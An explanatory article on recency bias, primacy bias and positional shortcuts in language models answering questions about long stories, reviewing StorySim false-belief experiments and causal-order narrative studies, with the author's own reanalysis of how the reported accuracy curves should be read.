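# Recency bias and over-reliance on early context when language models reason about long stories

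## What do recency bias and over-reliance on early context mean when a model reads a story?

Facts change as a story unfolds, so to answer a question about it well, a language model must find the events that bear on the question, wherever they appear in the text. Models sometimes seem to answer based on position instead. Recency bias is a tendency to favour what a text states late when the question does not call for it. Early-context reliance, also known as primacy bias, is a tendency to favour what a text states early when later events have made it wrong or irrelevant. A positional shortcut is a rule that picks an answer by where it appears in the text, such as "give the last location mentioned".

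### How a story question reaches a model

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, and it has to hold more than the story. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts instructions, earlier messages and documents towards the window, as well as Claude's reply and extended thinking. Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, and those steps take up space in the same window as the story.

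Context windows have grown quickly. Developers once often trained models with windows of 512 to 2,048 tokens, according to *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages, enough for several novels. But even when a passage fits in the window and the model receives it, the passage may not affect the answer.

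The researcher sends the model a single block of text, the prompt, which usually contains instructions, then the story, then the question. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces a story generator named StorySim, whose prompts begin with ground rules. All characters start in the hallway. Characters in the same place see where a person goes when leaving, and characters in different places cannot see each other. The story always contains enough information to answer the question. The events follow in bare sentences about who enters which room, and the question comes last. Without such rules, a reader could fairly object that a character might have heard footsteps or made a good guess. The order of the parts also matters, because many language models process text strictly from left to right and so go through the whole story before they reach the question.

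### Ana and Ben

A very short story can show the problem. Ana and Ben meet in the kitchen. Ben sees Ana go to the garden. Later, Ana goes up to the attic without Ben seeing her. Where does Ben think Ana is?

Ben thinks Ana is in the garden, because his belief changes only with what he sees, and the last thing he saw her do was leave for the garden. Working this out means finding each of Ana's moves, checking whether Ben saw it, and keeping the latest one he saw. The rule "give Ana's last location" produces the attic, while "give the first place the two of them shared" produces the kitchen. Getachew and Saparov saw the kitchen type of mistake often enough to name it the first common location error. Each of the three methods gives a different place, so a single question shows which one an answer agrees with.

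### Three senses of positional bias

Researchers use "recency bias" and "primacy bias" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Liu and colleagues use the terms to describe accuracy. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and placed that document early, in the middle or late. Accuracy was often highest when it was near the beginning or end, even though the right answer stayed the same. A position effect is a change in accuracy that occurs when only the position of the needed passage changes. To test for one in the story of Ana and Ben, a tester could add a few hundred moves by other people and place the three key sentences at different points in the text, keeping them in order. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) also uses the terms for accuracy,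 and reports that the advantage of early material fades once the input fills more than half of the context window. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the direction of the bias also differs between models, and cautions that task scores combine the effects of a model's own bias, the difficulty of the task and the length of the text.

A position effect need not favour any particular answer. When the key sentences are in a position where the model uses them poorly, it might answer "cellar" or decline to answer.

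In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) describe a different problem, in which a model's answers lean towards what came last. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, four short texts labelled Positive or Negative, followed by a new text to label. After three Positive examples and then one Negative, the model chose Negative for nearly 90% of the new texts, although the test set was balanced between the two labels. The model was swayed by an example that had no bearing on the new text, which is a different error from missing evidence in the middle of a text.

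In a second task, on factual questions, Zhao and colleagues measured the bias more carefully. They counted how often GPT-3 repeated the answer from each of the four examples, and subtracted how often that repetition would have been correct. The excess was 8.5 percentage points for the first example and 16.1 for the last. The subtraction matters because a model that often repeats the last answer isn't biased if that answer is often right. Similarly, if a story last places Ana in the attic, "attic" is the correct answer to "Where is Ana now?" and isn't evidence of recency bias. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) describe the opposite bias, called anchoring, in which early input influences the answer too much.

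A model can have either a position effect or a lean without the other. Suppose one model answers 70% of the Ana-and-Ben questions correctly wherever the key sentences appear, and all its wrong answers are "attic". It has a strong lean but no position effect. Suppose another model scores 90% when the key sentences are near the end and 50% when they are in the middle, with its wrong answers spread evenly over the rooms of the house. It has a large position effect but no lean. A graph of accuracy against position would show only the second model's problem, and a tally of wrong answers that ignored position would show only the first's.

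The remaining sense is the easiest to confuse with a rule about content that happens to coincide with position. If the model answers "kitchen", the first place in the story, it may be relying on early context, or it may be following a rule such as "people are where they met", which doesn't depend on sentence order. Adding one line at the start, in which Ana has breakfast on the balcony, is enough to distinguish the two. The balcony is then the first location in the text, but the kitchen is still the first one that Ana and Ben share.

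"Attic" is just as ambiguous. It may reflect recency bias, and Getachew and Saparov treat choosing the last location, regardless of what the observer saw, as a form of it. But a model that always reported Ana's true location would also answer "attic", even with no preference for late text. Telling the story out of order helps separate the two explanations. Suppose the story opens with Ana in the attic, where she went without Ben seeing, and then goes back to the earlier scenes in the kitchen and the garden. An answer of "attic" to that version cannot come from a preference for the end of the text.

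### False-belief stories and their controls

Ana and Ben appear in a false-belief story, one in which a character misses a change and so holds an outdated belief. Psychologists devised these stories for children. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, used in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). An experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk, and Anne moves it to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, given by 23 of 27 children without a diagnosis, 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome and 4 of 20 autistic children. The test assesses theory of mind, the ability to attribute to other people beliefs that may differ from one's own and from the facts.

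The Sally-Anne test doesn't catch every positional shortcut. It has only two locations, and the basket is both where Sally believes the marble is and the first location in the story, so a program that always gave the first location would pass. With Ana's third location, that program would fail, because the place where Ben last saw her is neither the first in the story nor the last.

A theory-of-mind question asks what a character believes. A first-order question, such as "Where does Ben think Ana is?", asks about a character's belief about the world. A second-order question asks what one character believes about another's belief. Suppose Cara is also in the kitchen, and Ben sees her watch Ana leave for the garden. Later, while Ben is elsewhere, Cara meets Ana in the garden and watches her go up to the attic. Cara now correctly thinks that Ana is in the attic. The answer to "Where does Ben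 think Cara thinks Ana is?" is the garden, because that is the last of Ana's moves that Ben saw Cara see. To answer, the reader has to track separately where Ana is, what Cara saw, and what Ben knows of what Cara saw.

A model can fail the belief question for reasons unrelated to beliefs, such as losing track of a move. The world-model question therefore asks only about what happened: "When Ana and Ben were in the kitchen together, where did Ana go?" The answer is again the garden. A wrong answer suggests that the model has trouble with the events themselves. If the model answers correctly but fails the belief question, the difficulty probably lies in whatever the belief question adds.

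This kind of control also predates language models. Debbie Zaitchik introduced a "false photograph" story in 1990, according to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first place, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The story has the same structure as the belief test, with an outdated photograph in place of an outdated belief.

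The two questions about Ana don't match exactly, though. Getachew and Saparov describe their world-model question as equivalent to the belief question, but it specifies the moment to look up, the time in the kitchen. To answer the belief question, the reader must first work out which moment matters. Some of any gap in scores could come from that extra step.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of this terminology comes from research on human memory. People who try to recall a list in any order do best on the first and last items and worst on the middle, a pattern called the serial-position curve. *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, a Stanford report, traced both ends of the curve to rehearsal. Participants who rehearsed aloud repeated the early items more often, and they recalled well whatever they had rehearsed just before the test. Interference is competition between versions of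 the same fact. Proactive interference is when earlier values make it harder to recall the latest one, and retroactive interference is when later values make it harder to recall the first. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, test for both with one list that keeps assigning new values to the same categories, asking for either the first value or the most recent. They note that retroactive interference is usually stronger in people, though this depends on the task. If a model answers "garden" when asked where Ana is now, it makes an old-value error, meaning that it gives an outdated value of the right variable, which is what proactive interference would produce. The terms apply to models more safely than the explanations do, because a model does not rehearse a list while it waits for the test. Liu and colleagues found it perhaps surprising that models show anything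 like the human curve, since their attention mechanism can in principle retrieve any token equally well.

### What a right answer leaves open

Song and colleagues point out that researchers mostly judge a model's reasoning from its output, and warn that performance that looks adequate can be unstable under small changes. Positional shortcuts can cause this instability. Whether a shortcut gives the right answer depends on the story and the question, as some variations on the Ana and Ben example show.

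| Story and question | Right answer | "Last location" | "First shared location" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story; where does Ben think Ana is? | garden | attic | kitchen |
| Ana stays in the garden; same question | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Ben leaves first, then Ana goes from the kitchen to the attic unseen; same question | kitchen | attic | kitchen |
| Original story; where is Ana now? | attic | attic | kitchen |

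An item is congruent with a shortcut when the shortcut gives the right answer, and incongruent when it gives a wrong one. The version in which Ana stays in the garden is congruent with the "last location" shortcut, so a correct answer to it is no evidence that the model avoided the shortcut.

The mix of items in a test can completely hide a shortcut. If 80 of 100 questions are congruent with "last location" and 20 are incongruent, a model that always gives the last location scores 80%. A model that tracks Ben's belief but gets one in five questions of each kind wrong also scores 80%. The difference shows only when the two kinds are scored separately. The first model then scores 100% on congruent questions and 0% on incongruent ones, while the second scores about 80% on each.

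Incongruent items are not conclusive on their own either. Both rules in the table give the wrong answer for the original story, but "give Ana's second-to-last location" gives the right one, the garden, without using any information about Ben. If Ana then moves from the attic to the cellar, again unseen, that rule gives the attic, while Ben still believes she is in the garden. The rule "give the place Ana went straight after the meeting" still gives the right answer after this change, but it fails if Ben watches Ana make another move, say from the garden to the shed.

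## What did a controlled story generator find, and why did its authors drop the recency claim?

Finding out which rule a model follows takes many stories like the one about Ana and Ben, with the important events at chosen points in the text. StorySim generates such stories automatically. When Getachew and Saparov first published it in June 2025, their abstract reported evidence of "recency bias and an over-reliance on earlier events" in the models they tested. For their 2026 revision, they ran the recency experiment on more models and found no significant evidence of recency bias. Their evidence for over-reliance on earlier events is one particular wrong answer, which models still gave often.

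### How StorySim builds a story

Every StorySim story starts from a storyboard, D = (C, φ, G, E, n). C is the set of characters, and φ is the set of actions they can take. G is a graph of locations whose links show where characters can move. E lists the events the tester wants at particular steps, and n is the total number of events in the story. The program places the events in E at their chosen steps and fills the remaining steps with random moves.

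In the main false-belief experiments, C contains eight randomly drawn names, φ contains only the action "enters", and G has six locations, each with exits to three others. With n set to 100, the model reads 100 sentences such as "Charlie enters room_3", then a question that depends on only a handful of them.

In an illustrative story, the two main characters, Ana and Ben, meet in the kitchen at step 10. At step 11 Ana goes to the garden, and Ben sees where she goes. StorySim then writes a stretch of random moves by the other six characters while Ana and Ben stay put. After that, Ana goes up to the attic without Ben seeing. The other six fill the rest of the story, and the model has to say where Ben thinks Ana is, which is the garden.

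The length of that middle stretch is the mislead distance, d: the number of events between the last move Ben sees and the later one he misses. Ana's unseen move falls at step 12 + d. Getachew and Saparov used distances from 5 to 80, with these results for the layout of the story:

| | d = 5 | d = 40 | d = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the garden (Ben sees) | step 11 | step 11 | step 11 |
| Ana goes to the attic (Ben doesn't see) | step 17 | step 52 | step 92 |
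| Events between the garden move and the question | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Events between the attic move and the question | 83 | 48 | 8 |

The stories all have the same length and the same number of relevant sentences, and the belief question always has the same kind of answer. Only the position of the misleading move changes, whereas a test for a position effect would change the position of the sentence that the model needs.

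This control depends on the program following its plan exactly. If Ben wandered into the attic at step 60 when the plan didn't call for it, the right answer would change, and a tester who hadn't noticed would mark correct answers wrong. The stories are very dull to read, but because they are randomly generated, it is unlikely that a model was trained on the same one.

The second-order stories add another observer, Cara, and another meeting, so the model can work out where Ben thinks Cara thinks Ana is. The generator can also change the setting while keeping the structure. In one version the characters jump in and out of holes in a field, and in another they join and leave conference calls.

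### Familiar stories and random ones

Before testing models on long stories, Getachew and Saparov used StorySim to reproduce the Sally-Anne test in five events. OpenAI's GPT-4 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100%. On random false-belief stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 scored 87%.

Length cannot explain the gap, since both kinds of story have five events. Familiarity probably explains some of it, because the Sally-Anne test was published in 1985 and any large model's training data likely includes many retellings. The random stories may also be harder in other ways, such as offering more places to choose from. GPT-4 still got a quarter of the questions wrong when the whole story was five sentences long. Some of its errors on hundred-event stories presumably have the same causes, which have little to do with where a sentence appears in a long text.

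Both versions of the paper mainly compare belief questions with world-model questions, using 100 second-order stories of 100 events each, with the mislead distance fixed at 30. The belief question is "Where does Ben think Cara thinks Ana is?" The world-model question asks where Ana went when Ben and Cara were in the same room as her. In another variant, Getachew and Saparov replaced the people with inanimate objects and asked where someone had moved the object.

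In June 2025 five of the eight models did better on the world-model question than on the belief question. The exceptions were GPT-4, R1 and Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. R1 had the highest belief score of all. GPT-4 and R1 were the only models in the recency experiment, and the comparison gives no reason to think that reasoning about beliefs was harder for them than tracking events.

The revision adds newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family. Most models again score higher on world-model questions than on belief questions. Getachew and Saparov also compared each model's two answers story by story, and found very few stories on which a model answered the belief question correctly but missed the world-model question. GPT-5.4 did this most often, on 10 of the 19 stories where it missed the world-model question.

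That is odd if the belief question is the world-model question plus an extra step. A model that cannot find where Ana went should be able to report what Ben thinks Cara saw only by luck. The wording of the world-model question may be part of the reason. All characters start together in the hallway, so a very literal reader could answer with the first room Ana entered. The belief question doesn't have this problem, because its answer depends only on the latest move that Ben saw Cara see.

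An experiment with more characters loosely fits this reading. Getachew and Saparov kept the story at 100 events and raised the number of characters from 10 to 40. The change had no significant effect on either GPT-4 or R1 on first-order belief questions, but GPT-4 improved markedly on the matching world-model question. They suggest that a larger cast prompts more accurate world modelling. It may also be that, with more names to draw from, the generator gives the two main characters fewer stray moves in the free steps before they meet, so the model has fewer other events to confuse with the meeting.

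The 2026 revision weakened or qualified other findings from the first version of June 2025. In the first version, every model except GPT-4 did better with people than with objects, but in the revision this holds for "some models". Belief scores in the first version also rose with size across three Llama 3.1 models, though three models are few to draw a trend from. In the revision, performance does not always improve with size. Three worked examples in the prompt also made little difference to the Qwen 3.5 models, apart from a 6% gain for the smallest.

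The revision also devotes more space to questions that no rule about Ana's locations could answer. In one story, a character keeps entering rooms shortly after another character does, and the model has to say whom he is trying to follow. In another, set among paintings, the model has to infer who probably doesn't like the paintings from one visitor's remark to another. Models had the most trouble with questions about goals, such as whom a character is trying to follow.

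### The claim of June 2025

In the recency experiment, Getachew and Saparov varied the mislead distance and gave each model 100 stories at each distance. They expected recency bias to make accuracy rise with distance. On first-order questions, R1's accuracy did rise, but GPT-4's was much lower and showed no apparent pattern.

They argued, reasonably, that if R1 had an explicit internal record of what Ben saw, the timing of Ana's last move would not affect its score. A reader who keeps track of Ben's knowledge can ignore the move to the attic whether it comes at step 17 or step 92. A real slope, up or down, therefore suggests that something in the model's behaviour depends on timing, but recency bias is only one possible explanation.

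The second-order results were less clear. Both models' scores jumped at distances of 30 and 40 and dropped again at 50. R1 still improved slightly overall, and Getachew and Saparov took this as a further sign of recency bias. But in their discussion of errors, they wrote that the second-order experiments did not clearly indicate that R1 used any particular heuristic.

Chance alone makes curves like these uneven. With 100 stories, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 14. The nine distances form 36 pairs, and roughly two of them would differ significantly at the usual 5% level even if distance had no effect. The jump at 30 and 40 may be larger than chance would produce, but there is no obvious reason why a story should be easier at those distances than at 50.

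### Answers that never arrived

Getachew and Saparov sorted the failures into three groups: replies that gave no location, replies that gave the place where the two characters met, and everything else. The first group was the largest for both models. GPT-4 tended to reply that it did not have enough information, although the prompt stated that it did. R1 ran out of tokens while still reasoning.

They also found that R1 improved largely because it gave fewer of these unfinished replies. A reply that stops before reaching an answer doesn't show a preference for late material, so that part of the rise in the curve isn't evidence of recency bias.

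A model's accuracy can rise substantially only because it runs out of room less often, even if it gets no better at choosing between locations. Suppose, as an invented example, that at a short mislead distance it answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gives 10 wrong locations and runs out of room on the other 40. At a long distance it answers 75 correctly, gives 15 wrong locations and runs out of room on 10. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but among the replies that contain an answer, 83% are correct at both distances (50 of 60 and 75 of 90).

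Looking only at finished replies can also mislead, because the stories on which a model finishes may be easier than the rest, and the mix of easy and hard stories can differ from one distance to another. A tester would do best to report the finished replies separately and rerun the unfinished ones with a larger allowance.

Getachew and Saparov print part of one of R1's unfinished replies, which shows what goes wrong. The question is about Alice and Bob, and another character, Georgia, has no bearing on it. R1 starts listing every move in the story and flags that Georgia enters room 5 at step 23 and again at step 35. It suggests this may be a typo, goes back over her earlier moves, concludes that she must have stayed where she was, and continues the list. It runs out of space at step 54, partway through another sentence about Georgia. According to Getachew and Saparov, the errors R1 reported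 in the story did not exist.

The story was only a hundred short sentences long, so the reasoning must have used up most of the allowance. R1 was working through the text in order and had apparently not yet reached a conclusion about Bob. Nothing in the printed reply suggests that R1 favored Bob's last location.

Getachew and Saparov suggested that R1 finishes more often when the misleading move comes later because the model struggles when the event that matters for the belief is less recent. But on their storyboard that event, the move to the garden, is at step 11 in every condition, so it never becomes more recent. One guess is that an early move to the attic gives R1 two competing locations near the start of its list and makes it go back and check more often. The cause could equally be something in the random moves that has nothing to do with beliefs.

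Rewording the prompt did not remove the problem. Getachew and Saparov tried a dozen versions on GPT-4 and R1, with 50 trials each, and counted how often the models failed to answer. Some versions told the model to check again if information seemed to be missing. Most wordings made no significant difference, and where the gaps were large, the original wording usually did better. Asking the models to reason step by step did not significantly improve accuracy, and changing how random GPT-4's word choices were had little effect or made results worse.

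### What changed in the revision

The 2026 version tests six models on the same kind of stories: GPT-4, R1, a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Getachew and Saparov report no significant evidence of recency bias. They still show accuracy at each mislead distance, to demonstrate what StorySim can control and how much scores vary when the story changes slightly.

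On first-order questions, four of the six models performed almost identically at short distances but diverged at longer ones. On second-order questions, accuracy did not correlate with distance. The ranking of the models also changed sharply between the two types of question, with o3-mini first of the six on first-order questions and last on second-order ones.

Getachew and Saparov also changed their account of how recency bias should affect accuracy. In 2025 they expected it to raise accuracy as the mislead distance grew. In 2026 they say it is reasonable to hypothesize that models give Ana's last location, especially if she makes her final move late in the story. A longer mislead distance puts that move later, so under this account recency bias should lower accuracy as the distance grows.

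| | June 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the experiment | GPT-4, R1 | those two and four more |
| Expected effect of recency bias as distance grows | accuracy rises | wrong "last location" answers become more likely |
| First-order result | R1 rises, GPT-4 shows no pattern | wide spread between models |
| Second-order result | erratic, with a slight rise for R1 | no correlation |
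| Conclusion about recency bias | evidence for it | no significant evidence |

The new data would be enough reason to withdraw a claim based on one model's curve. But the storyboard had already created a problem for the claim before anyone tested more models.

### Which way should the curve slope?

The following argument is inferred from the published storyboard, not reported by Getachew and Saparov. Under graded recency bias, a model is more likely to choose a location the closer its sentence is to the question. The garden is always 89 events from the question, while the attic is 88 − d events away and so gets closer as d grows. The model should therefore choose the attic more often as d grows, and its accuracy should fall.

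A simple model makes this exact. Let a location's weight shrink by a constant factor with each event that separates it from the question, so that a sentence k events back has weight e^(−λk). The number λ is the strength of the recency bias, and at λ = 0 the model has none. Let q be the odds that a model without the bias would choose the garden over the attic. With the bias, the odds become

q × e^(−89λ) ÷ e^(−(88 − d)λ) = q × e^(−λ(d + 1)).

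Taking logarithms gives log q − λ(d + 1), a straight line that falls as d increases. If q is 9, the unbiased model would choose correctly 90% of the time. With λ at 0.02, the biased model chooses the garden 89% of the time at a distance of 5 and 64% of the time at a distance of 80. The exponential is used for convenience, and any weighting that favours later sentences gives a falling curve.

By contrast, a model that always follows the rule of giving Ana's last location answers "attic" at every distance, so its curve is flat at zero. If it follows the rule on only a random 30% of stories and tracks Ben's belief perfectly on the rest, its curve is flat at 70%.

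| What the model does | Accuracy as the mislead distance grows |
|---|---|
| Tracks what Ben saw | flat, near 100% |
| Leans towards later sentences | falls |
| Always gives Ana's last location | flat at zero |
| Gives her last location on 30% of stories and tracks Ben on the others | flat at 70% |
| Runs out of room less often at long distances | rises |

R1's rising curve is the opposite of what graded recency bias predicts, and a strict rule does not predict it either. Fewer unfinished replies would produce it. A real effect on the choice of location could also produce it. A model may mix up Ana's two moves when they are close together, and a longer gap may make them easier to keep apart. That would be interference between similar facts, which does not require any preference for the end of the text.

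By the same reasoning, the revision's results don't rule out a recency bias on second-order questions, although Getachew and Saparov conclude from the lack of correlation that there is none. A flat curve is evidence against a strong graded bias, but a model that gives Ana's last location on some fixed share of the stories would also produce a flat curve. Unfinished replies could also hide a weak graded bias if they became rarer as the distance grew.

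Counting the attic answers would be a more direct test. Their share should rise with distance if recency bias is graded, and be high at every distance if the model follows a strict rule. The error charts in the June 2025 version group "attic" answers with other errors, so they don't show this share. They do show that when R1 gave a definite but wrong location, it most often named the place where the two characters had met, which is the kitchen in Ana and Ben's story, so the attic cannot have been its most common wrong answer.

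The results for GPT-4 are less clear. It gave wrong locations other than the meeting place much more often than R1 did, and the attic could account for many or few of them. As the distance grew, GPT-4 refused slightly less often but named the meeting place about as often. The answers that replaced refusals must have been either correct or other errors, and accuracy showed no clear pattern. Some of them may have been "attic", but the trend is slight and the data are noisy, so the evidence is weak.

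### The error that remained

Getachew and Saparov found that the kitchen answer, the first common location error, was R1's most frequent definite mistake on first-order questions. GPT-4 made it often on both first-order and second-order questions, and in the revision, o3-mini made it frequently on second-order questions. These counts cover older models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.5 were tested on the belief and world-model questions but not in the mislead-distance experiment, so its error counts don't show how often they answer "kitchen".

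On first-order questions, GPT-4's rate stayed roughly constant at every mislead distance, which fits a mistake about the early scene itself. The meeting at step 10 and the departure at step 11 are the same distance from the question in every story, so moving the attic sentence does not affect which of the two a model chooses.

The June 2025 abstract attributed the error to over-reliance on earlier events, and Getachew and Saparov suggest that the model memorises the place where it first finds the two characters together. The storyboard makes this difficult to confirm because the right answer is also early, only one step after the wrong one. A graded preference for early text, as strong as in the example above, would raise the odds of the kitchen (step 10) over the garden (step 11) by about 2%. That would help a model avoid the attic, but it could hardly explain why the model so often picked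 the kitchen over the garden.

A strict rule has a different problem. All the characters start in the hallway, so a model that took the ground rules literally and looked for the first place Ana and Ben share would answer "hallway". The storyboard first makes them meet in the kitchen.

Ana and Ben never meet again after step 11, so the kitchen is also the last place they were together. In a first-order story, the first and most recent places two characters were together are usually the same room. A model could therefore answer "the kitchen" because that is where Ben last saw Ana. This would be reasonable in ordinary life, where seeing a person leave a room often doesn't tell you where they end up. But under StorySim's rules Ben does learn where Ana goes, and a model that doesn't apply this rule will answer "the kitchen". A model might also find the right scene but take the location from the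 wrong one of two neighbouring sentences.

Small changes to the storyboard could separate these explanations. Suppose Ana and Ben meet in the kitchen and again in the cellar, and then Ana leaves for the garden while Ben watches. A model that relies on the first meeting answers "kitchen", and one that relies on the latest meeting answers "cellar". Stating outright that Ben sees Ana enter the garden would test whether the rule about departures is the problem. If most of the wrong answers then disappeared, the model probably made them because it failed to apply the rule, with little influence from a preference for early text.

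The second-order result for o3-mini suggests that the difficulty of the question also matters. The model went from the best of the six on first-order stories to the worst on second-order stories, even though both have 100 events, so length alone can't explain the drop. Second-order stories have an extra meeting and require the model to work out what one observer knows about another. A model that loses track of this may fall back on a place where it can tell the characters were together. Choosing the meeting place would then be a result of the failed reasoning rather than its cause.

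## Do models favour the start, the end or the order of telling in other stories?

Events in StorySim appear in the order they happen, but many stories are told out of order. A detective novel may open with a body and explain the death much later. A reader who assumed that the event mentioned first caused the one mentioned later would get cause and effect backwards. This assumption is also a positional shortcut, but it relies on the order in which events are mentioned rather than favouring the start or end of the text.

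### Telling a chain of causes backwards

Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested for this shortcut with stories whose causes they knew in advance. They had a language model list random events, then linked a few of them into a chain where each event causes the next. The model then wrote a sentence for each link. Forward stories follow the chain from the first cause to the last effect. Reverse stories start with the last link, and each sentence names the effect before its cause.

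In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reverse story begins "The charity fundraiser was made possible because of the successful wine tasting event" and then explains that the exhibition led to the tasting. The wording makes the direction of each link explicit. The model must answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser, directly or indirectly. Forward stories fit the rule "the event told first is the cause", but reverse stories don't.

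A revised version, *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), covers about 2,500 stories, with chains of 4 to 20 events. OpenAI's GPT-4o did very well on forward stories and much worse on reverse ones, and its reverse scores tended to fall as the chains got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama 3.1 models also did much worse on reverse stories. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step didn't help much, and neither did worked examples in the prompt, even though one was a short reverse story.

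The stories were clear enough for people to follow. Three graduate students who had not worked on the paper received lists of events and put them in causal order, with two students reading each story. Both students got the whole chain right for 98% of a sample of 150 stories.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models often take the event told first for the cause. The models' accuracy scores fit that reading but don't establish it. A model that wrongly answers "no" when asked whether the exhibition caused the fundraiser may have reversed cause and effect, or it may have failed to connect the two events, perhaps because backward stories are harder to follow. A tester could separate the two by asking about each pair in both directions and reporting the answers together. A model that relies on the order of telling would also answer "yes" when asked whether the fundraiser caused the exhibition,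 while a model that failed to connect the events would answer "no" both times.

### How large is the effect of order?

The 2024 version also reports accuracies for stories built from CauseNet, a database of causal claims collected from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for some of these stories, and Yamin and colleagues made others by joining sentences from the web pages. They also asked GPT-4o whether one event in a pair typically causes the other, and sorted the pairs by whether its answer agreed with the story. For example, one story's chain of events leads from streambank erosion to higher prices, but GPT-4o answered that the first doesn't typically cause the second.

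These are GPT-4o's scores when it answered directly, without writing out any steps:

| Sentences and type of link | Forward | Reverse | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, expected link | 97.9% | 95.9% | 2.0 |
| Written by GPT-4o, unexpected link | 65.5% | 45.6% | 19.8 |
| From web pages, expected link | 95.5% | 92.4% | 3.2 |
| From web pages, unexpected link | 48.0% | 27.4% | 20.6 |

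The order of telling hardly matters when a model would expect the causal link anyway, but it matters much more when the model can't rely on what it already believes. Scores above 90% on reverse pairs, where the story gives the effect before the cause, show that models don't always take the event told first for the cause. A model that did would get most of these pairs wrong, however familiar the link.

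A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a sense of scale. Suppose GPT-4o follows the order rule on a share s of the pairs, and on the rest reads forward and reverse stories equally well, with accuracy a. The rule is always right on forward stories and always wrong on reverse ones, so

forward accuracy = s + (1 − s)a

reverse accuracy = (1 − s)a.

Subtracting one from the other gives s. Under this model, GPT-4o uses the order rule for 2 or 3% of expected links and about 20% of unexpected ones. For unexpected links in web sentences, a is only about 35%, so most of the errors there come from something else.

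The estimate assumes that the order rule always gives the wrong answer in a reverse story and that nothing else makes these stories harder. Both assumptions are doubtful. The sentences in the CauseNet reverse stories run backwards, but a single sentence can still name the cause first, so the rule sometimes gives the right answer. That would make the estimate too low. Reverse stories may also be harder for other reasons, which would make it too high. For example, GPT-4o's reverse story about a bankruptcy that ends in anger repeats the same image of burning rejection in all three sentences and is confusing in any order.

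### When the story contradicts what the model knows

Yamin and colleagues also wrote stories that contradict common sense, and told them forwards. In one, a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, the lack of sleep makes a woman happier, and her happiness improves her thinking. A model that followed the order rule would correctly say that the job leads to happiness in this story, because the job comes first. But GPT-4o usually got such questions wrong.

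The 2026 version repeats the test on CauseNet stories, again all told forwards:

| Sentences and type of link | Direct answer | Step by step | From an extracted chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o, expected link | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by GPT-4o, unexpected link | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| From web pages, expected link | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| From web pages, unexpected link | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

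A model that relied only on the order of telling would have done very well on every row. GPT-4o's background knowledge was evidently strong enough to outweigh both the text and the order. The revision also counts a link as unexpected only if the model both denies that it is typical and calls it atypical. About 5% of links met this stricter definition, compared with 39% of pairs under the 2024 definition, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount in both versions.

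In the 2024 experiments, models often wrote in their reasoning that the story contained the link but that the link was illogical, and then answered no, even when instructed to ignore outside information. In those cases the model had found the right passage, so the passage's position in the text can't explain the wrong answer.

The web-sentence stories are less natural than the label "real-world" suggests, because each one joins sentences from different sources after GPT-4o has judged that neighbouring sentences follow logically. In one version of the bankruptcy story, the first sentence is about a bully's anger after rejection, and the later ones are about lenders rejecting a loan application. The chain from bankruptcy to anger therefore depends on two meanings of "rejection". A reader could reasonably say that bankruptcy did not cause the anger, but the test would mark that answer wrong.

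The check with human readers doesn't fully address this. Both readers rebuilt the exact chain for 97.3% of the web-sentence stories, but they were arranging a list of events they knew formed a chain. They didn't answer the yes-or-no questions, so the check doesn't measure how often people would say yes to the bankruptcy question.

### Why did an extracted chain help?

The right-hand column of the table comes from a two-step method. The model receives the story and a shuffled list of its events, and arranges the events into a causal chain. A simple program then uses the chain to answer the questions. For example, it answers yes if the exhibition comes before the fundraiser in the chain.

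On the random-event stories, this made GPT-4o as accurate on reverse stories as on forward ones. Its accuracy on reverse stories was around 50% better than with the other methods. The model could therefore work out the direction of the links from a backward text. But when Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o the story together with the chain it had built, and asked the questions again, the improvement disappeared.

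They conjecture that building the chain makes the model reason across the whole story, and that seeing the story again makes it return to the shortcut. This is plausible, but when the story is added back, the model also takes over answering from the program. The story may distract the model, or the model may just be worse than the program at reading answers off a chain. None of the five methods gives the model the chain without the story, which would show whether the story is the cause.

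Part of the jump from 67.2% to 98.7% on unexpected links could also come from the format of the chain. A model can answer no when asked directly whether a stressful job and happiness are linked, but not when it has to produce a chain, because every event in a chain connects to every other.

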